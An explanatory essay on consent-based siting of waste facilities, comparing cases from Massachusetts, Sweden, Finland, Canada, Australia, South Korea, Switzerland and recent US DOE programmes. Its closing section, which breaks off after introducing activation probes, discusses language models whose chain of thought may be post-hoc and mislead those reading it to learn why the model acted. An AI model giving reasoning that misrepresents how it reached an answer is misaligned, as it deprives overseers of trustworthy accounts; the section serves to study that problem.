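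The *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act* turned consent-based siting into a procedure. A developer files a notice of intent, and the town forms a local assessment committee to negotiate on its behalf. The state holds briefing sessions and offers technical assistance grants so that the town can pay for its own advice. After a preliminary report on the project's impact, the developer and the committee negotiate a siting agreement that covers how the developer will reduce harm and what compensation it will pay. If they reach an impasse, arbitrators settle the terms.

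The law did not produce any plants. Developers made several proposals in the 1980s, and all of them failed. Most of the act is still law, although the legislature repealed one section in 1996.

One likely reason is that the law, like O'Hare and colleagues' book, took up the problem after somebody had picked a site. It reformed the "defend" stage and left the developer to decide and announce much as before. A town could bargain over the terms, but it had only limited grounds for keeping the plant out, and if it refused to agree, an arbitrator could settle the terms. Residents cared most about whether the plant would be built, but they were still being consulted on details. O'Hare and colleagues had warned that people treat offers of money as bribes, and such an offer probably looks worse when it comes with a plant they cannot refuse.

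The missing veto can't be the whole explanation, because other American siting laws did almost as badly. Eight states combined compensation with the power to override local governments. Gerrard's *Fear and Loathing in the Siting of Hazardous and Radioactive Waste Facilities* reports that scores of siting attempts and several billion dollars since the mid-1970s had produced, on new sites nationwide, one radioactive waste disposal facility, one hazardous waste landfill (at Last Chance, Colorado) and a handful of treatment plants and incinerators. The book's subtitle refers to a "misperceived crisis". If the country needed fewer new plants than officials had predicted, developers had less reason to keep raising their offers.

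### The Facility Siting Credo

Kunreuther, Susskind and Aarts set out the conclusions of the 1990 siting workshop in a pamphlet, *The Facility Siting Credo*. Susskind had led the first year of the research project behind O'Hare's book. The *Credo* kept negotiated compensation, but as a later step. It says people should first agree that the status quo is unacceptable and that a facility is needed, and communities should then volunteer to host it.

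The pamphlet advised that a developer could avoid the charge of bribery by meeting three conditions before it asked for volunteers. It should establish the need for the facility in an open process, guarantee that any site would meet basic technical and environmental requirements, and promise that the benefits would go to the whole community rather than a few individuals. The pamphlet also said that a community should be able to withdraw after volunteering, and that a binding referendum could help make the final decision legitimate.

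Kunreuther, Susskind and Aarts also thought that a developer should always have more than one possible site, even at the end of the process. The last community left may feel singled out. It can also demand far more than it would if the developer had an alternative.

Alberta invited communities to host a hazardous waste facility. Several were interested, and in the one that won, 79 per cent voted in favour. A losing community took out a newspaper advertisement saying that it should have won. In New York State, the waste company Browning-Ferris Industries posted an offer to local governments, and 19 volunteered within weeks to explore hosting a landfill. The number later passed sixty, but it counts places willing to discuss a landfill, not landfills themselves.

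Other examples cover nearby residents who have no vote. Before it opened a landfill for paper sludge at Hamilton, Ohio, Champion International promised to make up any loss in resale value to owners within two miles. Two appraisers, one chosen by the owner and one by the company, valued each property beforehand. If the company is right that the landfill will do no harm, the promise costs it little, and residents can rely on the promise even if they doubt that claim.

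The examples are weak evidence. Each is a few lines long, and nearly all are successes, so they don't show how often developers followed the same advice and failed. The 29-case study that Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1993 is better evidence because it included failures, but it found only that volunteering held "promise". The pamphlet itself said it was not a panacea.

### Six parts and what each one prevents

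The *Credo*'s fourteen principles overlap a good deal. Later national repository programmes relied mainly on six measures, each of which addresses a failure in the earlier cases.

| Part | What it involves | The failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | The developer says what it needs and waits for communities to come forward | Outsiders pick a place that never wanted to be on the list, as Congress did with Yucca Mountain |
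| Money for independent experts | The developer or the state pays for advisers whom the community chooses | Residents have to rely on the developer's data, which turned out to be wrong at Wilsonville |
| Stages | Desk studies, drilling and licensing each end with a decision on whether to go on | Spending at one site builds up until nothing could change the choice, as at Seabrook |
| Right of withdrawal | The community can leave, without giving a reason, until a known date | Opponents can protect themselves only by delaying everything |
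| Test of willingness | A referendum, a poll or a council vote | One official volunteers a whole county, as at Buan |
| Agreed benefits | A written agreement on payments, jobs and services, signed before the final decision | Promises change once the site is fixed, as they did on Wido |

The right to withdraw helps the developer as well as the town, because it makes towns more willing to volunteer. Suppose a town thinks a repository has a 40 per cent chance of leaving it $50 million better off and a 60 per cent chance of leaving it $50 million worse off. If the town must commit itself at the outset, the expected value of volunteering is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −$10 million, so it stays away. If it can wait for the site studies and withdraw if they show it would be worse off, the expected value is 0.4 × 50 = $20 million, minus the cost of taking part.

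However, the 20 depends on studies the town can believe. If every study comes from the developer and would be reassuring whatever the rock was like, the town learns nothing from them. It faces the same −10 at the end, so it leaves. The same happens if its right to withdraw runs out before the studies are finished. The right to withdraw is therefore of little use unless the town has independent advice and can still leave once the studies are finished.

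The reasonable version of the worry about bribes is that a town may accept money in place of information. If benefits add 15 to each outcome, the town stands to gain 65 or lose 35. Committing before the studies are done is then worth 0.4 × 65 − 0.6 × 35 = 5 on average, so a town that cares only about the average will sign without waiting for them, even though it will probably end up worse off. This is a good reason to guarantee safety first and discuss money afterwards, as the *Credo* recommended.

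### Sweden

Before Sweden adopted consent-based siting, its nuclear industry drilled test holes around the country without asking local residents. The drilling began in the late 1970s and met protests. On Kynnefjäll, a hill in western Sweden, residents kept watch from a hut for almost twenty years in case the drillers arrived.

In 1992 the industry's waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in Sweden and offered a feasibility study, which was a desk study of geology, transport and local effects with no drilling and no obligation. Two remote northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, accepted. Both held referendums after their studies were done and voted no, and SKB left.

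The open call had produced two refusals. SKB next approached municipalities that already had nuclear facilities, and some of their neighbours also took part. By 2000 it had completed eight feasibility studies, and it asked to drill in three places. Tierp refused, but Östhammar, home of the Forsmark nuclear plant, and Oskarshamn, which has another, agreed.

SKB spent several years drilling at both sites and chose Forsmark in June 2009, mainly because the rock there was drier and had fewer cracks at repository depth. A few months earlier, SKB and its owners had promised the two municipalities development projects worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in total, with three-quarters going to whichever one lost. The winner would get the jobs and investment anyway. This also made it harder to accuse SKB of buying Forsmark's consent, since Östhammar would have received more by losing.

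Swedish municipalities can veto a nuclear waste facility, although the law lets the government override the veto in exceptional cases if the project is nationally important and there is no better site. Municipalities could also use money from the national nuclear waste fund to pay for their own staff and experts.

Östhammar had a veto, but its council did not decide whether to use it until nine years after SKB applied for permission in 2011. In January 2018 the radiation safety regulator supported the application, but an environmental court advised the government not to approve it until SKB had resolved doubts about corrosion of the copper canisters. Östhammar cancelled a local referendum planned for that March. The council approved the project in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. SKB broke ground in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the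 World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

Before the Östhammar council voted, it could read the drilling results, a regulator's review and a court's objections. Of the communities in the three countries, Östhammar was most like the example town that waits for the studies. But its residents never got the referendum, so their representatives' vote served as the test of willingness.

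### Finland

Finland is further along than any other country, but it did not use an open call. In the 1980s the nuclear industry screened the country using maps and drilled at places it had chosen itself. By the late 1990s four candidates remained: Eurajoki and Loviisa, which had nuclear plants, and Kuhmo and Äänekoski, which did not. In 1999 the industry's waste company, Posiva, applied to build only at Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki.

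Up to that point, this looks like an unusually courteous form of decide-announce-defend. The difference is that a 1987 law bars the government from giving a nuclear facility approval in principle unless the host municipality agrees, with no provision for overriding a refusal. Posiva had to win over Eurajoki's council or go elsewhere. It agreed with the municipality to lease and restore an old manor house, then used as a home for the elderly, and to lend the municipality money for a replacement home. The council consented in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the government's approval in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

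If Finland counts as a success for consent-based siting, the local council's veto probably contributed more to that success than volunteering did. A developer that knows a council can stop the project has to take the council seriously from the start, even if the developer drew up the list of candidate sites.

Eurajoki gave up its veto before excavation of the repository, called Onkalo, began in 2004. Onkalo was first an underground laboratory for studying the rock. Cumbria's council had refused a similar laboratory partly for fear of lock-in. Eurajoki's council could no longer act on anything Posiva found underground and had to rely on the national regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK).

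Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021, and the ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. STUK did not publish its opinion until 4 August 2026, when it found that the facility met the safety requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the licence on 22 October, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). It was the first such licence in the world.

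The licence allows Posiva to dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, in about 3,300 canisters. They will lie 430 metres down, and Posiva expects to fill the tunnels until the 2120s. Posiva must send STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years. As of December 2026, Onkalo has not taken any waste. STUK still has to inspect it, and Posiva has given no start date, though Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027.

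### Canada

Canada followed the *Credo* more closely than the Nordic countries did. Its Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit founded in 2002, asked Canadians in 2008 how it should choose a site and published a draft process for comment the next year. The search began in 2010. NWMO considered only areas where at least one community had asked to learn more, and 22 did, according to NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024).

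Over the next decade, NWMO narrowed the list through increasingly detailed studies and talks with the communities, their neighbours and the First Nations (indigenous peoples) on whose traditional territories the sites lay. From 2020, two areas were left, both in Ontario. The northwestern area involved the municipality of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, and the southern area involved the municipality of South Bruce and Saugeen Ojibway Nation.

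The requirement for Indigenous consent came partly from pressure. In its *Statement to Members* (2024), Saugeen Ojibway Nation credited the requirement to its people and leaders, who had fought for it for decades. The nation had already refused another repository, at Kincardine.

Ignace signed an agreement with NWMO in March 2024, worth about C$170 million over the life of the project. Its residents were polled after the signing, so they knew what they would get, and in July the council declared the township willing. South Bruce narrowly voted yes in an October referendum. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirmed its willingness on 18 November, after a process open to all its members. Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the project at that point, according to NWMO's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024).

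Ten days later NWMO chose the northwestern area. It had kept two options open almost to the end, as the *Credo* advised, but only the northwestern one then had the agreement of both its communities. NWMO had judged the site safe, but consent may have decided between the two areas, rather than a final comparison of their geology.

Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation has kept more control than a one-off vote would give it. It agreed to proceed to the next phase and will run its own assessment of the project alongside the federal ones. NWMO has promised to comply with any conditions the nation sets. Ignace has already made its main decision. In May 2026 it announced receiving a lump sum of C$10 million under its agreement, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), which reposts an American Nuclear Society report. That is about C$6,700 for each of its roughly 1,500 residents.

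NWMO filed its first project description with federal regulators in January 2026. The repository will cost about C$26 billion. If the regulators approve it, construction will start in the 2030s and operation between 2040 and 2045, according to NucNet.

### Did consent find new places, or the usual ones?

Most of the communities that agreed in Sweden and Finland already had nuclear plants, and those that refused mostly did not.

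| Community | Nuclear plant there already? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | No | About 70 per cent against in a 1995 referendum |
| Malå, Sweden | No | 54 per cent against in a 1997 referendum |
| Tierp, Sweden | No, but next to Östhammar | Council refused drilling in 2002 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes | Council in favour by 38 to 7 in 2020 |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Council in favour by 20 to 7 in 2000 |
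| South Bruce, Canada | No, but one in the same county | 51.2 per cent in favour in a 2024 referendum |
| Ignace, Canada | No | About 77 per cent in favour in a 2024 poll |

The South Bruce figure comes from a news report that Awesome Capital (2024) reposted.

A sceptic could say that consent-based siting is an expensive way to find the places a planner would have picked anyway. Nirex chose Sellafield because opposition had driven it out of everywhere else. Developers of other unpopular facilities in the United States have also taken to building next to existing ones, as The Regulatory Review observes, and they did not need a national search.

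People near a reactor have several reasons to be more willing to host a repository. Many of them work at the reactor or know somebody who does, and they have watched the operator for decades. The spent fuel is also already in their municipality. If Eurajoki had refused, the fuel from Olkiluoto would have stayed in storage on the surface until Finland found another site. Accepting the repository was therefore partly a way to move existing waste somewhere safer, a reason that didn't apply in Storuman because it had no waste.

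The Nordic record shows that a community already living with a hazard can agree to a permanent version of it. It is much weaker evidence that a place with no such history will accept a landfill or a data centre if the developer asks for its consent. Alberta's hazardous waste plant is better evidence for that, and Ignace is too, with some reservations.

Still, having a nuclear plant does not guarantee that a place will agree. Cumbria had hosted Sellafield for decades when its county council refused Nirex permission for a borehole and later a laboratory. The siting method also made a difference, even where the location was predictable. SKB drilled at two willing sites and chose the one with the better rock, whereas Nirex ended up investigating Sellafield alone.

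Both Nordic countries also have small populations and fairly high trust in government. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, listed "the stability of the society" among the prerequisites for the licence. There are too few national programmes to separate the effect of the veto from the effect of other conditions in Finland.

### Whose consent counts?

Ignace is the exception in the table, but the repository site, near Revell Lake, is about 40 kilometres from the town and outside the township's boundaries. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation is roughly half as far from the site. A few small settlements, including Dyment and Borups Corners, are also closer than Ignace, but they have no municipal government that could have held a vote or signed an agreement.

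An open call lets a community define itself as the host. This is convenient for a developer, because a town some distance from the site can collect the project's benefits while bearing fewer of its risks. Neighbouring towns may then object that they get burdens without benefits, as in the disputes O'Hare and colleagues studied.

Dryden, a city about 100 kilometres northwest of Ignace, now makes that complaint. It provides government services for the surrounding region, and NWMO's own assessments found that it would experience significant social and economic effects. Unlike Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, it has no hosting agreement. In October 2026 its council decided to ask the federal government not to speed up approval of the repository. Its mayor, Jack Harrison, said NWMO had still not adequately addressed the effects on the city, but Dryden did not say it opposed the project.

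In June, the federal government put the repository forward as a possible "project of national interest" (World Nuclear News, *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, 2026). This status could streamline federal approvals. *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (Law, 2026) reports a concern that the official notice did not mention the long-term effects of transporting the waste, which will pass through many places that were not asked for their consent. The public can comment on the designation until 15 January 2027 (NetNewsLedger, *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment*, 2026).

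It is not obvious which communities should have a veto. If every town along the route had one, NWMO would probably never build anything, but a veto for Ignace alone would leave out people who live closer to the site. Sweden and Finland largely avoided this problem because their repositories lie inside the municipalities that voted. Canada could offer towns like Dryden compensation without a veto, which is roughly what Massachusetts offered its host towns. This might work better for neighbouring towns than it did for hosts, since neighbours would be negotiating over side effects rather than whether to live beside the waste.

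Canadian communities' right to refuse also comes from NWMO's policy, which other developers need not follow. In January 2024, the nuclear regulator approved a surface disposal site for low-level waste at Chalk River, northwest of Ottawa. Kebaowek First Nation challenged the approval, arguing that the regulator had not consulted it to the standard of free, prior and informed consent in the United Nations declaration on indigenous rights. A federal judge agreed and ordered further talks. The First Nation suspended the talks in September 2026, saying it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for giving consent, but the regulator denied this.

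On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the judge's decision and upheld the approval. According to nuclear-news, the court held that Canada's law on the declaration guides future legislation but does not add the consent standard to existing laws. Kebaowek First Nation thus lost its case over a facility much smaller than the C$26 billion repository that Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation could have stopped by refusing consent.

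## Can consent-based siting also follow a settled decision?

A community can volunteer, and even hold a vote, without having had a real chance to refuse. At Buan, one official volunteered the county against the vote of its assembly. Developers and governments elsewhere have also found willing hosts, but people outside the agreement then objected that nobody had asked them. Judging such a process requires knowing who agreed, what they agreed to, and whether the developer would have withdrawn if they had said no.

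### Kimba, South Australia

Australia has no nuclear power stations, but its hospitals, industry and a research reactor near Sydney produce radioactive waste. In 2015 the federal government invited landowners to offer sites for a national facility that would bury low-level waste permanently and store intermediate-level waste until the country had somewhere to dispose of it. By 2017 the government was considering two farms near Kimba, a small grain-growing town.

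The volunteers were individual farm owners, whom the government would pay four times the market value of the land. It had to ask their neighbours separately. It promised not to impose the facility on an unwilling community, and it offered the host district a package worth A$31 million. In Kimba's postal ballot in late 2019, 452 people (62 per cent) voted for the facility and 282 against. Around Hawker, where the government was considering another site, voters narrowly rejected the facility in a similar ballot, and the government dropped that site. It would therefore probably have accepted a "no" from Kimba's voters too.

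The Barngarla people hold native title, legal recognition of traditional rights, over much of the surrounding region. Only residents and ratepayers of the Kimba district could vote, and most Barngarla people live elsewhere. Their corporation asked the council to include native title holders, and the council refused. The corporation sued for racial discrimination but lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020, because the council had applied the same rule to everyone.

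The corporation also held its own ballot, in which 83 of 209 eligible members voted, all against the facility. It pointed out that only 452 of the 1,033 people eligible across both ballots, or 44 per cent, had supported the plan. In doing so, it counted everyone who didn't vote as unsupportive. Of those who voted in either ballot, 55 per cent were in favour, so the Barngarla would have lost a joint ballot on these numbers. Their better argument was that the townspeople could not consent for them.

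In February 2020 the resources minister, Matt Canavan, announced that the government had chosen Napandee, one of the two farms near Kimba. The government then tried to have Parliament name the farm in legislation, which would have left a court very little to review. The Senate resisted, and in 2021 Parliament passed a version that left the decision to the minister, by then Keith Pitt, who had spent more than a year promoting the bill and the site. The law required him to invite and consider comments from people with an interest in the land before deciding, and he chose Napandee in November 2021.

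The Barngarla corporation challenged the decision in the Federal Court, and Justice Natalie Charlesworth set it aside in July 2023. Australian courts describe prejudgment as a commitment to a conclusion so firm that no evidence or argument could change it, which is close to the definition of an empty consultation. The corporation had to show only that a fair-minded observer, knowing what Pitt had said and done, might reasonably suspect that his mind was closed. It did not have to prove that it was closed, which makes the test practical for outsiders, who have only a minister's public words and actions as evidence.

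But the ruling did not give the Barngarla a veto. A minister who had been more careful in public could have considered their objections and lawfully chosen the same farm. The site was abandoned only because the next government decided not to appeal or try again. Its resources minister, Madeleine King, announced that decision in August 2023.

### Kincardine, Ontario

Since 1974 Ontario Power Generation, an electricity company owned by the province, has stored low- and intermediate-level waste at the Bruce nuclear site on Lake Huron. The municipality of Kincardine, which includes the site, approached the company about a permanent solution. The two signed a memorandum in 2002 and commissioned a study of three ways to manage the waste, all of which would have kept it at Bruce. The study found all three feasible, and in April 2004 the council chose a repository 680 metres underground.

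Kincardine's council limited its consent by resolving that no spent fuel could go into the repository. The company agreed to pay Kincardine and the adjacent municipalities C$2.1 million, and Kincardine alone another C$1.6 million, but only once it was satisfied that residents clearly supported the plan. In a telephone poll in early 2005, 60 per cent were in favour and 22 per cent against. The whole group of municipalities would also receive C$1.05 million a year, so the neighbouring towns had less reason to complain than Dryden has today.

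But the agreement left out the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose traditional territory includes the site, and people around the Great Lakes, many of whom objected to burying waste 1.2 kilometres from the shore. More than 62,000 people signed a petition against the project.

The federal review was thorough, but it considered alternatives very late. A panel appointed in 2012 sent the company 515 requests for information and endorsed the repository in May 2015. In February 2016 the environment minister, Catherine McKenna, asked for a study of other locations. The company replied with map coordinates for two kinds of rock that together covered more than 70 per cent of Ontario. This area was too large to compare usefully with a single site, so Bruce remained the only real candidate.

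In 2013 the company promised the nation that it would not build the repository without the nation's support. On 31 January 2020 the nation's members voted 1,058 to 170 against it, and the company withdrew its licence application that May, 18 years after the memorandum with Kincardine. The company had settled on Bruce long before the vote, but because of its promise the vote could still stop the project. Without that promise, the nation might have had to go to court, as Kebaowek First Nation later did over Chalk River, and it could have lost.

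### Gyeongju, South Korea

After its defeat at Buan, the South Korean government turned siting into a contest. It again offered 300 billion won and a particle accelerator, and a law passed in 2005 added a fee for each drum of waste and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. This time it excluded spent fuel from the facility. Four local governments entered and held referendums on 2 November 2005. Among those where at least a third of voters took part and a majority voted yes, the one with the highest share of yes votes would get the facility.

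| Place | Turnout (per cent) | In favour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gyeongju | 70.8 | 89.5 |
| Gunsan | 70.2 | 84.4 |
| Yeongdeok | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Pohang | 47.7 | 67.5 |

Any of the four towns could have refused by voting no, which is a great improvement on Buan. The problem was that the government also used the result to rank the towns. Support of 70 per cent, which would comfortably win an ordinary referendum, would have lost this one, so local officials had a reason to campaign for every vote.

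Critics said this is what happened. In Gyeongju and Gunsan, almost 40 per cent of eligible voters registered for absentee ballots, far more than in a normal election. Opponents accused officials of collecting the applications door to door and spending public money on the yes campaign. They also complained of appeals to the old rivalry between the southeast, where Gyeongju is, and the southwest, where Gunsan is. These complaints cast doubt on the exact percentages, but they are less convincing as evidence that most people in Gyeongju were really opposed, since the vote there was nearly nine to one in favour.

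Residents also voted before anyone knew the site well. A committee had judged all four sites suitable, so the vote, rather than geology, decided between them. When builders started digging at Gyeongju, they found weaker rock and more groundwater than expected, and the facility opened in 2015, about five years late. By then the city could not withdraw. It had in effect committed itself before the studies were finished, as a town may do when the benefits are large enough.

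The site is on the coast next to the Wolsong nuclear plant, well away from the centre of Gyeongju, where many of the voters lived. People in the city and on the coast later quarrelled over which area should get the company headquarters. Ulsan, a city of more than a million people, begins a short distance down the coast, but its residents had no vote.

### Does payment undermine consent?

Gyeongju's result suggests that enough money will produce consent, but a Swiss survey found the opposite. In 1993 the Swiss nuclear industry's waste organisation was considering a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste at Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports the results of interviews with 305 people in the area.

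The interviewers asked people to suppose that experts had examined the proposal and that the federal parliament had decided to build the repository in their community. When asked whether they would accept it, 50.8 per cent said yes. The interviewers then added that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which varied between interviews from about $2,175 to $6,525. Support fell to 24.6 per cent, which means that about 80 of the 155 people who had accepted the repository without payment rejected it once payment was offered.

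People who turned down the money were then offered more, and only one of them changed their mind, so it is unlikely that the rest were simply bargaining. The economists also checked whether people took the payment as a sign of danger, but only about 6 per cent thought that a larger payment meant a larger risk. They concluded that many people had been willing to accept the repository out of civic duty, and that the offer of payment made it feel like a commercial deal, which they had no duty to accept. When they repeated the survey in places that might host a different repository, for more dangerous waste, the offer of payment reduced support from 41 to 27 per cent.

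There are several reasons to be careful with this finding:

- The same people answered both questions within minutes. Some may have guessed that the interviewer was testing whether they could be bought, and wanted to show that they could not. A separate group who heard only the offer with payment would have been a better comparison.
- Nobody was going to receive any money, so it cost nothing to refuse it.
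- The payments were cash for individuals. A new school or a fund for the village might have seemed less like a bribe, as the trust fund did at Grayrocks.

The village's later vote also fits the theory poorly. In 1994 a majority of Wolfenschiessen's voters supported the project, which by then included a large annual payment to the municipality. The canton refused, narrowly in 1995 and more clearly in 2002. Swiss law has since removed the cantons' veto.

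The survey's wording also matters. It asked people to imagine that parliament had already picked their village, and the money came on top of that decision. Payment may look worse when it follows a choice someone else made. A village that had volunteered, satisfied itself about safety and then negotiated a price, as the *Facility Siting Credo* advised, might feel differently. Neither the Swiss survey nor Gyeongju, where the government announced the prize at the start, tests that order. Together they show that the effect of money depends a great deal on how and when a government offers it.

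### American policy from 2012 to 2026

After the Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain, it appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future to find another way. In January 2012 the commission recommended a consent-based process, run by a new organisation outside DOE. The commission left communities to decide how to establish their own consent, but thought the best evidence would be that the state, any affected tribe and the local government were all willing to sign binding agreements.

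Congress did not create the organisation. DOE held public meetings about consent in 2016 and published a draft process in January 2017, but the first Trump administration dropped it and tried to revive Yucca Mountain. The Biden administration started again. In 2023 DOE gave $26 million to 13 consortia of universities, non-profits and companies to talk to communities about hosting temporary storage for spent fuel. The process would have three stages: planning, site screening and negotiation. According to DOE's *Funding Provides Engagement and Training Resources for Communities*, the department was still in the first stage and was not yet looking for volunteers.

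The consortia finished in March 2026. In *Latest Updates from the NE-8 Program* (2026), PNNL, a national laboratory that works for DOE, counts more than 550 meetings and other events, including 25 with tribes and over 90 with governments. The consortia also gave out more than 36 community grants. These figures measure activity and don't show whether any community had moved closer to accepting waste.

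In January, before the consortia had finished, the Department of Energy (2026) invited states to express interest in hosting "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses". These would make nuclear fuel, reprocess it after use and dispose of the waste, and might also have reactors and data centres. The department asked states to describe their economic priorities, the activities they wanted to host and how they would share the costs, but did not ask for evidence that any town or county agreed.

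States had nine weeks to reply. DOE hoped the campuses would open in 2027, according to *DOE lays out fuel cycle goals in RFI to states* (2026), a report in the American Nuclear Society's magazine, Nuclear News. Canada took 14 years just to choose a site. The same report cited an unnamed source who had told Politico that the administration meant to steer "billions, if not hundreds of billions" in nuclear development to states that took spent fuel.

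DOE received 28 applications from 26 states, and on 28 July it announced agreements with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, according to Nuclear News' *Five states named Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus finalists* (2026). DOE estimated that the campuses could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, and the law firm Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) describes them as non-binding. Binding hosting agreements would come later.

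West Virginia joined the finalists in September and left the same month. On 1 December DOE announced that it was drafting hosting agreements with Tennessee, Oklahoma and Utah. Eggers (2026), in *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site*, reported that Louisiana and Idaho were out of contention. But Mullenix (2026), in *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus*, reported that Idaho was still talking to DOE.

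### What the states told their residents

Residents can object to a plan only if they know where it would put the waste. The states differed widely in how much they revealed. Most of the details in the table come from Nuclear News' two-part *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (August 2026).

| State | What became public | Where the waste might go |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | The full 151-page response and a slide presentation | A 300-square-mile corridor of state-controlled land in Tooele County |
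| Tennessee | A 207-page response, at first with some communities blacked out | Not settled; possibly the Cumberland Plateau |
| Idaho | A 113-page response | No firm offer; it suggests a repository in Utah |
| Louisiana | A plan for three separate hubs | Possibly salt domes under the seabed, reached from Port Fourchon |
| Oklahoma | The full response was not available in early August | Possibly boreholes a mile deep |
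| West Virginia | A response that a newspaper obtained with a records request | Four sites, including a quarry near Harpers Ferry |

Nuclear News called the document Tennessee's full response, but Bacallao (2026), in *Tennessee could get $50B for storing nuclear waste*, found that the public version concealed the names of some communities that might host the waste. The document's length hardly matters to those communities, because they most needed to know which places were named.

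Oklahoma residents heard they were finalists before they could read the offer. In *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato*, Kingfisher (2026), a Cherokee activist and longtime opponent of nuclear projects, objected that the governor had volunteered the state and that its people would be test subjects for an unproven disposal method.

Utah was the most open. It named one place, Tooele County, and published its reasons. But this meant that Utah had already chosen its site before DOE compared it with anyone else's. Idaho suggested that its own waste might end up there too.

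A state may keep its shortlist of sites secret, as Nirex did in Britain, to avoid alarming places it will soon rule out. But secrecy is harder to defend in a programme that claims to rest on consent, because people can't agree to a proposal they haven't heard of.

### Can a governor consent for a county?

DOE has good reasons to start with the states. Nevada's state government led the long fight against Yucca Mountain. In New Mexico, local officials wanted a private company to store spent fuel in their area, but in 2023 the state passed a law to stop it. A town's consent is therefore of little use to DOE if the state opposes the site. Governors are also elected, and they can bargain for more than a small county could.

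West Virginia's withdrawal showed that a state can still leave the process. Its energy office had offered four sites without consulting residents or local officials, according to Evan Halper's Washington Post article, reposted by nuclear-news as *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). One was an old, flooded quarry on a Civil War battlefield, popular with bungee jumpers. Pasha Majdi, who heads the county commission there, "thought it was a joke". In the document offering the sites, the state had assured DOE that "social buy-in and community alignment are foundational".

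The Charleston Gazette-Mail obtained the document and published the details in September. Governor Patrick Morrisey first called the report fake news and said West Virginia would not be a dumping ground. His administration said his word overrode the written offer, which had proposed recycling and temporarily storing spent fuel (McElhinny, *Administration*, 2026). The state withdrew on 30 September, according to the News and Sentinel's *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (2026).

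DOE let West Virginia withdraw, so the state's refusal held. A DOE spokesman credited the programme's success to letting states and local communities "decide for themselves". But local people in West Virginia got that chance only because a newspaper had requested the records. Otherwise, they might have learned about the quarry after the state had signed a hosting agreement.

Tennessee is a harder test, because its government wants to continue and many of its counties do not. The state expects Oak Ridge, which has a national laboratory and a long nuclear history, to host most of the campus, but it has not committed to putting the repository there. Eggers reported that, as of 2 December, officials were examining parts of Clay, Morgan, Pickett, Rhea and Scott counties on or near the Cumberland Plateau. Most of the jobs could therefore go to Oak Ridge and the waste elsewhere. The $50 billion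 figure is a statewide total and does not indicate how a governor would divide it.

The commissions of Clay, Morgan and Rhea counties all voted against the campus in the autumn. In November, Fentress County's executive announced that the state had formally confirmed it was no longer evaluating that county (Chase, 2026, *Fentress County No Longer Being Evaluated for Nuclear Waste Repository*). Tennessee may have been responding to local opposition there, or it may have found the geology unsuitable. But it was still considering counties that had voted no, so a vote against the campus did not automatically remove a county from the list.

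According to The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Moves Forward on Nuclear Campus* (2026), six county commissions have passed resolutions against storing or disposing of nuclear waste. A state official has told several counties that they are no longer under consideration, but the counties want that in writing. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents several of the local governments, wrote to the state on 2 December asking it to finish its site studies and hold public meetings before it signs anything binding. State legislator Ed Butler wants Congress to withhold money from any agreement that Tennessee's legislature has not approved.

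No state has signed a hosting agreement yet, and DOE still has several to choose from, so it is too early to call the programme decide-announce-defend. Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate in law, so Congress would probably have to act before DOE could build a permanent repository in Tennessee, Oklahoma or Utah. The terms of the agreements will matter more than the governors' enthusiasm. If Tennessee's agreement lets the chosen county refuse after seeing the site studies, its residents will have roughly the same power to refuse that Östhammar had. But if the state commits to providing a site before a county is chosen, the county will be consulted when Tennessee can no longer easily accept a refusal.

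## Do AI systems deliberate after they have already chosen?

Contracts, votes and maps usually show when a government settled on a site, but a language model leaves no such record of when it settled on an answer. Its chain of thought always comes before its answer, whether or not the reasoning influenced the answer. If the model had in effect already chosen before writing it, the chain of thought is post-hoc deliberation and may mislead anyone who reads it to learn why the model acted. Researchers try to find out when a model chose by reading its internal activity or by interrupting its reasoning partway.

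### How probes and steering work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations hold the results of the computation so far, in a form that people cannot read directly.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads something specific from the activations, such as a coming answer. To build one for yes-or-no questions, researchers run the model on several hundred questions and save its activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. They then let the model finish and sort the saved activations by the answer it eventually gave. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

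w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Here μ(yes) and μ(no) are the average activations before a "yes" and before a "no". On a new question, the researchers measure how closely the activations align with w. If this alignment predicts the answer, the activations contained information about the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

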